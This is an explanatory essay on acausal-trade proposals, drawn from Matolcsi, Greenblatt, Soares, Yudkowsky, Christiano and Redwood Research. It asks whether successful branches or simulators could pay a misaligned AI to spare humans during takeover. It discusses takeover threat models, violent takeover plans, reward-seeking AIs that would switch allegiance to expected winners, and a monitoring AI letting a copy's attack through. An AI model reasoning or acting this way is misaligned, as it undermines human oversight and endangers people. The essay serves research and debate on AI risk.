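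The commenter doubted that this arms race would happen, because a sensible AI would ignore the number of simulations on both sides. The two sides would then strike a bargain whose terms depend on who was likely to win. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a pie, and Alice would win a fight for it 99% of the time. Bob can offer to give her the whole pie if he wins, in return for a slice if he loses. Alice would gain a pie in 1% of cases and give up a slice in the other 99%, so she breaks even when the slice is about 1% of the pie. Bob's slice therefore can't be much larger than his chance of winning. Humanity's share of a failed branch has the same limit, and the commenter saw no guarantee that it would be enough for a billion years of survival rather than one.

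Greenblatt and Matolcsi both accept the limit, but they disagree with the commenter about how much humanity would have to give up to survive. Greenblatt agreed that people shouldn't be able to trick an AI out of more than this limit, but he thought a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would be enough to keep people from being killed. Matolcsi said he only wanted to trade away part of humanity's own share.

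Matolcsi also replied that rival simulations take few resources to run, but change the young AI's decision only if somebody rewards it for taking the Earth, and that reward has to be larger than humanity's. An AI with linear returns would not give two planets to gain one, while some people would give far more than one planet to save an Earth.

This reply works well for a paperclip maximizer. If the rival simulations pay nothing, they add a third possibility, in which the young AI's choice doesn't affect the number of paperclips. This makes the real world and the human simulations less likely in the same proportion, so comparing a gain of ten planets in one with a loss of one planet in the other gives the same result as before.

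The reply does not work for an AI that wants only to survive, because a victorious AI could use almost no resources to grant a long life to every simulated copy that took over. Matolcsi raised this possibility in his post and wrote that he did not know how to reason about it. After Greenblatt pointed out that other civilizations could also run simulations to influence such an AI, Matolcsi agreed that it was less likely to hand its universe over to humanity. He still expects it to leave people alive, because doing so takes very few resources and improves its chances if humans are running the simulation.

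### Distant rewards for AIs trained on reward

Companies train AIs partly by scoring their behavior and reinforcing whatever scores well, and an AI might come to pursue the score itself. A July 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it thinks the grader rewards. It may want the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

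In February 2026, Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, published "Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?" In May he restated its argument in Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which covers a wider family of AIs that want to do well in training or to stay in use. He argues that many of these AIs would take very little to satisfy, so whoever ends up in power will probably use a few resources to reward those whose earlier behavior was helpful. They could reward past actions retroactively, or give the AI reason to suspect that it is in a simulation, which Bostrom called anthropic capture. An AI that expects such rewards has a reason to serve its future rulers even if they never contact it. Mallen calls this plausible but quite uncertain, and his May account supports it with reasoning rather than experiments.

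Mallen worries that parties other than the developers could make the offer. Distant rewards encourage an AI to be loyal if it expects its developers to remain in control, but to help overthrow them if it expects a misaligned AI or a human rival to win. He thinks these rewards would sway the AI most when the stakes are highest, because many parties would want to influence it then, and because training may have taught it to suspect that dramatic situations are tests. For example, an AI monitoring a copy of itself might let an attack through if it expected the attacker to win and reward it afterwards.

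This weakens the idea that humanity could win such AIs over by being generous. Human survivors can offer a paperclip maximizer more planets than a rival would, but any future ruler can easily give a reward-seeker a perfect score. Matolcsi points out that the payment takes most of the resources, but that no longer protects humanity when the payment is a score. The AI's allegiance then depends mainly on who it expects to win and how many copies of it each side would run.

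Mallen's countermeasures could also interfere with Matolcsi's plan. Redwood Research suggests giving these AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to behave, so that outsiders have little more to offer them. Developers could also try to train an AI to respond only to their own incentives. One method is to train several copies in situations that look identical, with different people choosing what to reward in each, and then use only the copy that the developers rewarded. A future usurper would find it harder to bribe an AI that had thoroughly learned to respond only to its developers. If that AI took over anyway, it might also ignore rewards from successful branches, unless it counted the people there as its developers.

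It is not clear how many AIs of this kind would ever be in a position to take over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, suggests that an AI concerned only with the return on its current action is less likely to try than one that wants reward over a whole task. Mallen also doubts whether an AI capable of taking over would still be seeking reward. Once it saw that nobody was scoring it, it might act as though training were continuing, fall back on other motives, or reflect on what it wanted and reach an unpredictable conclusion. He expects reflection and competition to favor more ambitious goals. An AI that came to want the resources of a whole universe would weigh the planets it was offered against those it could gain by taking over, as a paperclip maximizer would.

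## What sparing humans costs and what must be paid

An AI that wants a whole universe will weigh any offer against what it loses by leaving people alive. The figures in the earlier examples, a loss of one planet and a reward of ten, were only illustrations. The real loss depends more on time than on the planet. If sparing people delays the AI's expansion by a year, it loses the chance to reach about three galaxies, and the successful branches have to make up for those as well.

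### The condition for a deal

Planets are an awkward unit for losses of such different sizes, so it helps to measure everything as a share of the reachable universe. As before, *s* is the measure of the successful branches that pay, and *f* is the measure of the failed ones. Let *y* be the share of its resources that each successful branch pays, and *c* the share that an AI gives up to keep people alive. An AI with linear returns that weighs outcomes by measure gains from the deal when

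*s* × *y* > *f* × *c*.

This condition is the same as the earlier one, but with shares of a universe instead of planets. Both kinds of branch start from the same Earth in the same expanding universe, so equal shares would yield about the same number of paperclips. If *f* includes every failed branch, *y* has to cover the payments to every kind of AI that took over, not only the paperclip maximizers.

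Soares put the condition differently in an exchange with Greenblatt under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the offer is worthwhile to the AI when 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe is more than the cost of preserving the humans. 1/*X* is *s*, 1/*Y* is *y*, and Soares in effect sets *f* to one. This is accurate enough when nearly every branch fails, but if half of them succeed, it overstates the required payment by a factor of two.

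### Matter, sunlight and stored minds

The philosopher Toby Ord works out the size of the reachable universe in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal sent from Earth today can only reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

One star is therefore a share of about 2⁻⁷⁵, since 2⁷⁵ is roughly 4 × 10²², which falls within Ord's range. This is the source of the 75 in Soares's remark that if humanity was 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory, the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers. With *s* at 2⁻⁷⁵ and *y* at 1 (paying everything), the left side of the condition equals one star. The number caused much confusion in the comments, and Soares later explained that it marked the point at which a star becomes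 unaffordable and was not an estimate of humanity's chances. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach of our radio signals, which would move that point to about 71 coincidences.

The Earth is a far smaller share, roughly 10⁻²⁸ of the matter in reachable stars, given that it has about a 333,000th of the Sun's mass and Ord takes the average star to have half the Sun's mass. Its share of the light is smaller still, about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, because Ord puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the power available in the whole reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

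Keeping people as stored brain scans would take very few resources. Greenblatt estimates that eventually running the scans in a reasonable way would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, and adds that much of the resource use comes from saving the person in the first place. Another commenter suggested moving everyone into a simulation or onto a space station of roughly a trillion tons, then making a new Earth a few thousand years later. The station would have less than a billionth of the Earth's mass, and the AI could use the old Earth immediately. But under Matolcsi's terms, the AI would earn far less for scans than for leaving people physically alive.

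### Why a small share is not free

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, argues that such low costs are no reason to expect an AI to leave the Earth alone without payment. He was answering people who say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell to capture its light. To leave a hole that lets sunlight reach the Earth, the AI would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily afford to if he wanted to, but being rich doesn't make him want to. An AI that did care about people could keep them alive with far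 fewer resources than the solar system offers. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 billion watts, which is a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

He then asks whether people could buy the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if it were worth more than that to him and he had no cheaper way to get one. Some people expect the economic law of comparative advantage to guarantee a deal. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours and still have 30 of each.

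The example depends on the assumption that Sylvania continues to exist, but Freedonia might gain more by seizing Sylvania's land than by buying its hot dogs. Similarly, an AI can probably use $77 worth of sunlight to make more of what it values than people could make for it. Horses could still do some work after cars arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of their hay. One reader of the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, began by accepting that if superintelligences don't care about people, they will not spare them any sunlight.

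Matolcsi accepts all of this but proposes that a successful branch pay Arnault to leave the people in the failed branch alone, since they still have only a cookie to sell. The offer has to be worth more to him than anything else he could do with the $77. If there is one paying branch for every hundred failed ones, it has to be more than $7,700. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply to an offer of $5,000, even though both sums are trivial to a billionaire. This is why *c* has to measure what the AI could have made from the resources, not how little people need to live on. It also rises if somebody else bids for the same people or the same planet.

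An AI that doesn't want more resources has no better use for the sunlight, so *c* is close to zero. Yudkowsky expects few AIs like this to be in charge. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies make more money from AIs that work tirelessly on hard problems, and he thinks training for this produces minds that can always find a use for more energy.

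### The cost of delay

Matolcsi concedes in his post that an AI that spares the Earth may lose more from delaying its expansion into space than from giving up the planet itself. The fastest way for an AI to launch probes might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would leave it uninhabitable. If the AI spares the Earth, it has to build its industry somewhere else, such as Mars, and may start expanding later, when some galaxies will be out of reach.

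The radius of Ord's sphere is about 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the sphere loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and gives the absolute loss as about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Matolcsi cites both figures correctly. Ord gave the same proportion earlier in *The precipice* (2020), where he argued that the relative loss is what matters. The percentage is almost the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, so the estimate barely depends on how fast the AI's probes travel.

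At this rate, the Earth's matter is worth no more than about a billionth of a second of delay. A reward of ten planets would therefore be far too small to compensate an AI that expected to lose a year.

An AI could lose more by waiting if there are alien civilizations, because they might claim space that it would otherwise have taken. Matolcsi reasons that any expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since they would already have conquered the Earth if they were more common. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in a hundred million of that space by waiting a year. This bound is rough, because a sphere with a radius of 100 million light-years loses three parts in a hundred million of its volume when its radius shrinks by one light-year. An AI with neighbors that close on every side could therefore lose somewhat more than he allows.

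| What the AI gives up | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Earth's matter | about 10⁻²⁸ |
| Running stored minds (Greenblatt) | far below 10⁻²⁵ |
| One star | about 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| One second of delay, at Ord's rate | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One year of delay, at Ord's rate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One year of delay, at Matolcsi's bound | 10⁻⁸ |

The only delay that matters is the one before the AI launches its probes. After that, people can stay on Earth for a billion years without slowing its expansion. If the AI waited a billion years to launch, it would lose about a fifth of what it could have reached.

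Delay that the AI would have chosen anyway doesn't count either. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what follows by even one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to take time to solve its own alignment problem and to think carefully before sending out probes it might not be able to control. If this takes years, the AI can build its factories away from Earth in the meantime. He would be surprised if keeping humanity alive added more than a year.

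The AI doesn't lose any sunlight by sparing humans until it is ready to enclose the Sun, and by then it may be able to work out whether anybody will pay. One commenter noted that it could keep people alive until then and kill them if the trade fell through. Greenblatt replied that this would save the sunlight but not the costs around the takeover, which he expects to be most of the total.

### How much delay a payment can cover

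Greenblatt tried some figures that he considered conservative. He supposed that evolved life, meaning people and any aliens like them, ends up with 1% of the measure and spends a millionth of its resources on saving others from being killed by AIs. Multiplying the two gives

0.01 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁸,

or one part in a hundred million. If nearly all the remaining measure belongs to failed branches, *f* is close to one and the AI gains whenever *c* is below this figure.

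That is fifty times what the AI would lose from a year's delay at Ord's rate, so the payment would make up for about fifty years of delay. At Matolcsi's bound, it would make up for exactly one year, and the AI would gain nothing by agreeing. The next table shows how the required payment grows with the delay if the paying branches still have 1% of the measure. These are break-even amounts, so an actual offer would have to be higher.

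| Delay | Share lost at Ord's rate | Payment needed | Share lost at Matolcsi's bound | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
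| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | everything |

Even for a delay of decades, the payment is a small part of what a successful civilization would own. If people divided the reachable universe equally among the roughly eight billion now alive, eighty people's combined share would be one part in a hundred million. Matolcsi uses this comparison to show how few people would need to take part, but adds that the number would be somewhat higher because alignment may be less likely than not to succeed and the AI needs a margin.

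He thinks it would be easy to raise one part in ten million for payments like these. If successful and failed branches had equal measure, that would be ten times his upper bound on the loss from a year's delay. If the successful branches had only 1% of the measure, it would cover five years of delay at Ord's rate but only about five weeks at the upper bound. He proposes that the simulators find out how much an AI expects to lose from the delay and commit to giving it significantly more, instead of offering a fixed sum.

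The condition becomes hard to meet when success is very rare. If one branch in a billion succeeded, its inhabitants would have to give up a fifth of everything they owned to cover a one-year delay at Ord's rate, but almost nothing to cover a planet alone. If one in ten billion succeeded, they couldn't cover the year at all. Matolcsi and Greenblatt both accept that a trade would be difficult at odds like these, though the size of the paying measure is a separate dispute. In terms of Soares's coincidences, each an event with even odds, survivors who gave up everything could buy a star if victory required 75 of them, but a year's delay only if it required 32 or fewer.

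### Why the price could be much higher

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that an AI that left people alive would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future, because it couldn't turn its first planet into an ideal base. This is hard to believe if lost galaxies are the only loss, since by Ord's figures an AI would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1% of what it could reach. Even at Matolcsi's bound, losing 1% would take a million years, and an AI that could use every planet except the Earth would surely not be delayed that long.

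Habryka's argument is much stronger when waiting is dangerous. During an extra year, someone might build another hostile AI, an asteroid might strike, or something else might deprive the AI of its power. The AI then risks losing the whole universe, not just the galaxies at its edge. If the year raises its chance of losing everything by one in a million, its expected loss is 10⁻⁶ of the universe. That is 5,000 times Ord's figure for the yearly loss and 100 times the loss that payment could cover on Greenblatt's figures. Greenblatt agreed that strong competition between AIs could make an AI lose a great deal by delaying.

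Habryka allowed that sparing people might not cost much once the AI was certain of victory, though he thought it would still cost too much to be worth paying for. Matolcsi's terms let the AI stop people from building rivals, so the cost depends on how quickly it can make itself secure without killing everyone.

An AI that discounts the future, valuing what it gets now more than what it gets later, would also lose a lot from delay. If it discounts by 1% a year, putting off all its plans for a year would lose it about 1% of everything it values, or 50 million times Ord's figure. If the paying branches had 1% of the measure, they would have to hand over everything they owned to make up for that loss. Such an AI would also care most about what it could use soon, and the Earth is a much larger part of the solar system than of the reachable universe. Greenblatt raised the problem but found it unclear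 how discounting would work across simulations and separate branches. For example, an AI that measured time by its own experience might count a reward at the end of a simulation as arriving almost at once.

However, Matolcsi points out that some AIs might not care much about losing star systems at the far edge of the universe. A year's delay would matter less to them than Ord's percentage suggests.

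A gentler takeover is the hardest concession to get from the AI. An AI that has not yet won may be racing against people and other AIs, and its quickest plan may involve weapons of mass destruction. Matolcsi admits that the amount he would deduct from the AI's payment for killing people is negligible compared with the value of a better chance of winning. He doesn't expect the AI to attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but thinks it might well use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to control.

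Suppose a violent plan raises the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point. By giving it up, the AI loses 1% of a universe in expectation, so paying branches with 1% of the measure would have to give away everything to match that loss. Greenblatt's 10⁻⁸ would be enough only if restraint lowered the AI's chance of winning by less than one in a hundred million. He first suggested payments of between one part in a billion and one part in ten million. He later added that one part in ten million would only influence what the AI did once it had almost complete control, and that changing the takeover itself would take much more.

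The deal therefore protects people best when killing them would do little to improve the AI's chances of taking over. Matolcsi wrote to Habryka that he couldn't see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in a takeover.

An AI that cares about people even slightly might spare them for a smaller payment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues this in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where he disputes that an AI would "care so little about humans that it just kills them all". He thinks the practical reasons for killing people, such as avoiding a future conflict with them, are relatively small and would be decisive only for an AI that was otherwise indifferent. He also thinks humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist.

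If an AI gave a millionth of its universe to people out of the same sort of concern, it would accept a delay of 5,000 years at Ord's rate, or 100 years at Matolcsi's bound, without any reward. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which applies to AIs that don't care about people at all. Matolcsi left kindness out of his proposal because it is a separate reason for hope, but kindness and payment would add up, so a payment would only have to cover whatever the AI's own concern did not.

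Neither is likely to outweigh a real advantage in the fight for control. Christiano still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Matolcsi quotes that estimate when he warns that an AI might accept the deal but kill a great many people before it is secure enough to honor the deal.

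## Whether successful branches are rich enough and can find the right AI

Successful branches could pay a misaligned AI for a year's delay if they hold 1% of the measure, but not if they hold a ten-billionth. Nobody can observe this measure, and commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* disagreed about it by many orders of magnitude. They also disagreed about whether successful branches, even if rich enough, could work out which AI to pay.

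### A 20% chance and 20% of branches

A 20% chance that alignment succeeds doesn't necessarily mean that it succeeds in 20% of branches. The outcome may depend on future luck, such as who falls ill or which experiment works, in which case branches would differ. Or it may depend on how hard alignment is, in which case nearly every branch has the same outcome.

If a branch has failed and the outcome depended on luck, successful branches with 20% of the measure still exist and can pay. If the outcome depended on the difficulty of alignment, the failure is strong evidence that alignment was hard and that almost every other branch failed too, leaving few or none to pay. Soares guesses that the outcome is already "grossly overdetermined", though he doesn't know in which direction.

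A UDT agent may still accept the deal, because it judges the policy from a standpoint where success was possible. In this case, the agent must give weight to worlds where the facts of computer science are different. Greenblatt thinks the trade works even without a multiverse, as long as such an agent starts from reasonable probabilities. Soares points out that we still have no good account of how to be updateless about logical facts.

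Simulations avoid part of this difficulty, because a young AI may not know how hard alignment was. One commenter argued that the AI could become nearly certain of humanity's failure only by gathering evidence, such as how intelligent people are, and that it would have to commit before then to pass Matolcsi's test. If the AI initially gives humanity a 20% chance of success, and thinks friendly simulators are about as likely, that probability is well above the one in eleven at which a reward of ten planets breaks even. Another commenter replied that superintelligences trading acausally can take as long as they like to work things out. That is true of mature AIs, but Matolcsi's rules are meant to bind an AI before it matures.

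### Seventy-five coincidences

Each even-odds quantum event that must turn out well for humanity halves the measure of the branches where everything goes right. After 75 such events, those branches have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the original measure, and survivors who gave up everything could only just buy one star for the failed branches. Soares used the number only to make this point.

Soares had earlier used the number 75 in a different argument. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, an imaginary opponent suggests that an AI might give up one star system in case its makers' decision to release it had depended on whether it would share. The AI would keep that star system only if it thought the chance of this was smaller than one star system's share of the universe. Soares replies that becoming that confident takes only about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which a superintelligence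 could probably gather by studying how humans work.

The next table shows what survivors could offer if they gave up everything and nearly all other branches failed. It uses Ord's figure for what an AI loses by delaying its expansion.

| Coincidences needed | Share of branches that succeed | Longest delay the survivors could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a thousand | 5 million years |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 5,000 years |
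| 30 | 1 in a billion | 5 years |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 40 hours |
| 50 | 1 in a quadrillion | 2 minutes |
| 75 | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 4 millionths of a second |

Earth's matter is such a small share of the universe that survivors could pay for it even if success took as many as 93 coincidences, but only if sparing people caused no delay.

Nobody knows how many coincidences a failing civilization would need. Soares roughly equates the luck required with the amount of information needed to specify an aligned AI, beyond what people already know. He would not be shocked if losing branches outweighed winning ones by 2⁷⁵ to one. That would only mean that humanity was more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other outcome.

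Matolcsi found it hard to believe that the chance of success could be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵, even over five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, or El Salvador's president could legalize experiments with designer babies that turn out to work. Each of these is unlikely, but even a tiny chance that any one of them leads to success would exceed 2⁻⁷⁵.

### How far back the paying branches split off

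Matolcsi also asked why the count should start from today rather than from 200 years ago. His plan requires a successful civilization similar enough to ours that a proposal written here is evidence that someone there would carry it out, but the two civilizations don't need to contain the same people. He expects most civilizations that build AI to be unsure beforehand whether they will succeed, which would give even the successful ones a reason to make such plans.

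Soares replied that going further back yields more surviving branches but weakens their motive to pay. Branches that split off just before the disaster contain the same people who are about to die here, so any survivors would have the strongest motive. But chance has had almost no time to change anything, so almost none of these branches survive. In branches that split off decades earlier, different people have been born, and some of those populations are much better at handling AI. More of these branches survive, but their people have less in common with those who died here and many more failed worlds to consider. The widest group is all evolved life, some of which might care about any other evolved species.

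Where to stop depends partly on who counts as the same person. Soares recalls a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it. By that standard, even a branch that split off a few seconds ago contains somebody else. Matolcsi uses a looser standard and expects most branches two years from now to contain someone with his memories and ID card, who would want to save the other versions of him.

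He also points out that survivors with more failed worlds to save have more successful branches to pay from, so what matters is the ratio between the two. The condition for a deal supports him, since it depends on *s* / *f* and not on the number of failed worlds. Soares's own example shows how the payment would work. Suppose one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, a fictional civilization far more competent than ours, and nearly all the rest resemble Earth and die. Each dath ilan can toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion dead civilizations, then spend a millionth of its resources on saving it. Across all the branches, each failed civilization is offered

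10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵

of a universe. (Soares wrote "one-in-a-quintillion", but his figures give one in a quadrillion.) This is tens of millions of stars, yet it would make up for less than three minutes of delay.

Soares has other doubts about help from branches that split off early. Their inhabitants might care more about populations closer to their own, such as versions of themselves that almost died. They would also have trouble distinguishing civilizations that fell from ones that never existed, a point that led to a long argument.

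### What the value of safety work implies

Matolcsi argued that such tiny odds conflict with Soares's choice of career. Quantum chance helped determine that Soares was conceived rather than a less talented sibling. If all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's life's work could not change it by more, because those events helped determine whether he would exist. In that case, he would do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria.

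Soares answered that he found the tiny odds much more plausible over years than over decades, since 50 years is long enough to "reroll the population dice". Matolcsi then made the same argument for a single year. He estimates at least a 0.1% chance per year that someone as important as Soares dies, becomes seriously ill or is ruined by a scandal, and says that a chance 10 or 100 times smaller would make no big difference. People also lose weeks of work to smaller misfortunes. So a year from now, a branch at the 90th percentile of luck should contain at least a hundredth of a year more of such work than a typical branch.

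Suppose the branches that succeed from today have a measure of 2⁻⁷⁵. Even if all of them are among the luckiest tenth, the success rate within that tenth is only ten times as high, or about 2⁻⁷². The extra hundredth of a year can't have raised the chance of success by more than this, so a full year of work raises it by at most about a hundred times as much, or 2⁻⁶⁵. Matolcsi gave a looser limit of 2⁻⁶², which is about one in five quintillion. At that limit, a year of safety work would save at most two billionths of a life among the eight billion people alive today. He granted that this might still be worthwhile with the whole future at stake, but he thought Soares should work on malaria if the figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

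Greenblatt made the argument with different numbers. He guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. A single bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, so one bit can change the risk by at least that much. Many people over 50 would exist in both of the resulting branches and care about other versions of themselves and their children, so people in the successful branches should be willing to pay.

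For a split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined about ten bits of randomness sparing Soares an illness and giving him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it lowers the risk by about one in 10 trillion. The branches where this happens have about a thousandth of the measure, so they alone add roughly 10⁻¹⁶ to the measure of success, which is still about four million times 2⁻⁷⁵.

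Soares first replied that it doesn't matter how firmly physics has settled the outcome, because people in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether they would live or die should still try to live. Another commenter added that a person can have reason to join an effort whose outcome only many people together can affect, as with voting. Both points help explain why someone might work on safety, but neither shows that the successful branches would be any richer.

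In his fuller answer, he said he had been talking about worlds where Earth is doomed. He agreed that in some worlds he considers plausible, the chance of success from today is far above 2⁻⁷⁵, and that these worlds give his work its point. If people in the doomed worlds could go back 50 years, he thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save them. His best guess was that saving them starting from 2024 would take more than 75, but he had not thought about it much and expected that arguments could change his mind. He thought 75 was obviously too few only for people at the very last moment, who can already hear "the thunder of the self-replicating factories".

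This answer exposes a gap in the argument from careers. Suppose Soares thinks it equally likely that his work lowers the risk by two in 10 billion or that it makes almost no difference. On average it lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, which is enough to motivate him. But if his work in fact makes almost no difference, the successful branches may have almost no measure, and that is also the case in which most people die. Greenblatt acknowledged the problem, noting that he had averaged over logical facts when the question was about quantum branches. The argument still shows that someone who expects to make a difference can't also hold that success is rarer than 2⁻⁷⁵ in every plausible world, but it supports much weaker conclusions about the worlds where humanity most needs to be rescued.

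Even if the argument worked completely, a success rate of one in 10 billion would leave the survivors poor. If they gave up everything, they could make up for about six months of delay, which Greenblatt conceded would be "rough from a trade perspective". They could pay comfortably only if success were fairly common among branches or among civilizations of some kind, as he and Matolcsi both believe it is.

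Matolcsi suggested several ways to make an AI's low estimate of humanity's chances matter less. The simulators could run some simulations in which people are less coordinated and less prepared than we are, so that an AI facing an incompetent humanity would suspect that a more competent one was simulating it. They could simulate a much smaller universe, so that the AI would suspect its simulators were far richer than anyone it could see. They could also interfere with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances. An AI in the real world then couldn't trust its own low estimate. Matolcsi was unsure whether this last method was ethical.

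Greenblatt replied that such devices matter only for an agent that follows causal decision theory or understands decision theory poorly, and that worlds with more measure would take more to pay for. He thought paying for less competent civilizations made sense as insurance, but the case for insurance does not depend on what any AI believes about simulations.

### Choosing an AI at random

Survivors with enough resources also need to know what the misaligned AIs want. In a comment under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares objected that AIs in the failed branches would make many different things. Perhaps 1% of branches survive, 1% make paperclips, 1% make giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors never met the AIs that won elsewhere, so they would find it hard to work out what those AIs wanted. Soares allowed that they might get people an asteroid in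 many of the failed branches by spending some stars on a mixture of likely goals, but he thought it looked "pretty dicey".

A commenter under Matolcsi's post tried to show that the payments would be impossibly large. If it takes 100 bits to describe which misaligned AI a civilization has built, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. Paying ten planets to each would take about ten times as much matter as the observable universe contains. The commenter concluded that even simulators who spent everything could cover only one possible AI in 10,000. The commenter had overstated 2¹⁰⁰ by a factor of about a thousand, but ten more bits would make the figure correct.

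Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to pay every possible AI. Each successful branch can spin "a big quantum wheel" and pay whichever AI comes up. To set the odds, the civilization in that branch would simulate the creation of many misaligned AIs and see how often each goal appears. An AI with a rare goal would be paid in few successful branches, but it also takes over few failed ones.

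The condition for a deal shows why this works. For one particular goal, such as making gold obelisks, let *m* be the share of the failed branches where an AI with that goal takes over, and *r* the share of the successful branches that pay for it. The AI gains when

*s* × *r* × *y* > *f* × *m* × *c*.

If the winners sample accurately, *r* equals *m* and the two cancel, leaving *s* × *y* > *f* × *c*. This is the same condition as if only one kind of AI were possible, so the number of possible goals doesn't matter, even if it is as large as 2¹⁰⁰.

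Without the randomness, civilizations that reasoned alike might all pay for the most common goal, and AIs with other goals would get nothing. A second commenter suggested that the successful civilizations might instead compute an average over the possible AIs. For an AI with linear returns, 1% of the full payment in every successful branch is as good as the full payment in 1% of them.

Another commenter illustrated the idea with resurrection. Someone who tries to recreate a dead friend from a random file will almost certainly produce a stranger. But if people in enough branches try, the stranger is someone whom people in another branch were trying to recreate, and everyone, including the friend, is recreated in some branch.

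Sampling errors raise the required payment. If the winners choose obelisks half as often as they should, *r* is half of *m*, and they have to pay twice as much to win over an AI that wants obelisks. The winners can cover a modest error by adding a margin to the payment, but an AI whose goal they almost never choose would have no reason to accept.

Matolcsi worried that this argument might contain a mistake, because acausal reasoning is difficult. If it does, he would go back to his original plan, where he thinks the objection doesn't arise. In that plan, simulators can study the AI they are simulating and pay it in whatever it values, so they don't have to guess what an AI in another branch wants. An AI in the real world only has to think it may be simulated.

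### The argument over entropy

Soares thought the sampling errors would be enormous. He described them in terms of entropy, which measures how widely a set of guesses is spread. Each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely candidates and so halves the chance of choosing any particular one.

He compared the winners to someone studying a box of gas that was once all in one corner and has since spread out. That person can use the gas's pressure and temperature to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles. But almost no plausible arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards, as the real one would. Similarly, the winners could easily invent a plausible fallen civilization, but they would struggle to find one that had really existed in another branch with any appreciable measure. Most of their payments would therefore go to AIs that nobody ever built.

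Soares guessed that the winners would still have more than 50 bits of excess entropy after spending a star's worth of resources or more on the problem. If one branch in a billion succeeded, that would add 30 bits, bringing the total to more than 80, and beyond 75 bits the winners can't buy a star. He thought 1,000 bits was also quite possible, in which case they could buy practically nothing.

Matolcsi answered with an example of two AIs in very different worlds. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation that aliens run in another galaxy. God tells both AIs that they are the only two in existence and that one of them is in a simulation. If the simulated AI gives up a simulated planet, it will get ten real ones, while the real AI will get nothing for giving up a planet. Neither can tell which it is, so both should give up a planet.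 The aliens have then influenced the AI that wants paperclips without ever simulating it or knowing what it wants.

Soares said the thought experiment misleads by having God announce that there are only two AIs. An ordinary AI sees an orderly world that physics explains well, and gives some probability *P* to living in a real branch. If the simulators choose which world to simulate from a distribution with *N* bits of entropy, the chance that they chose this particular world is about 2⁻ᴺ, so the AI should give the simulation a probability of only about *P* × 2⁻ᴺ. To make up for this, the simulators would have to run an exponentially large number of simulations and have the resources for all of them.

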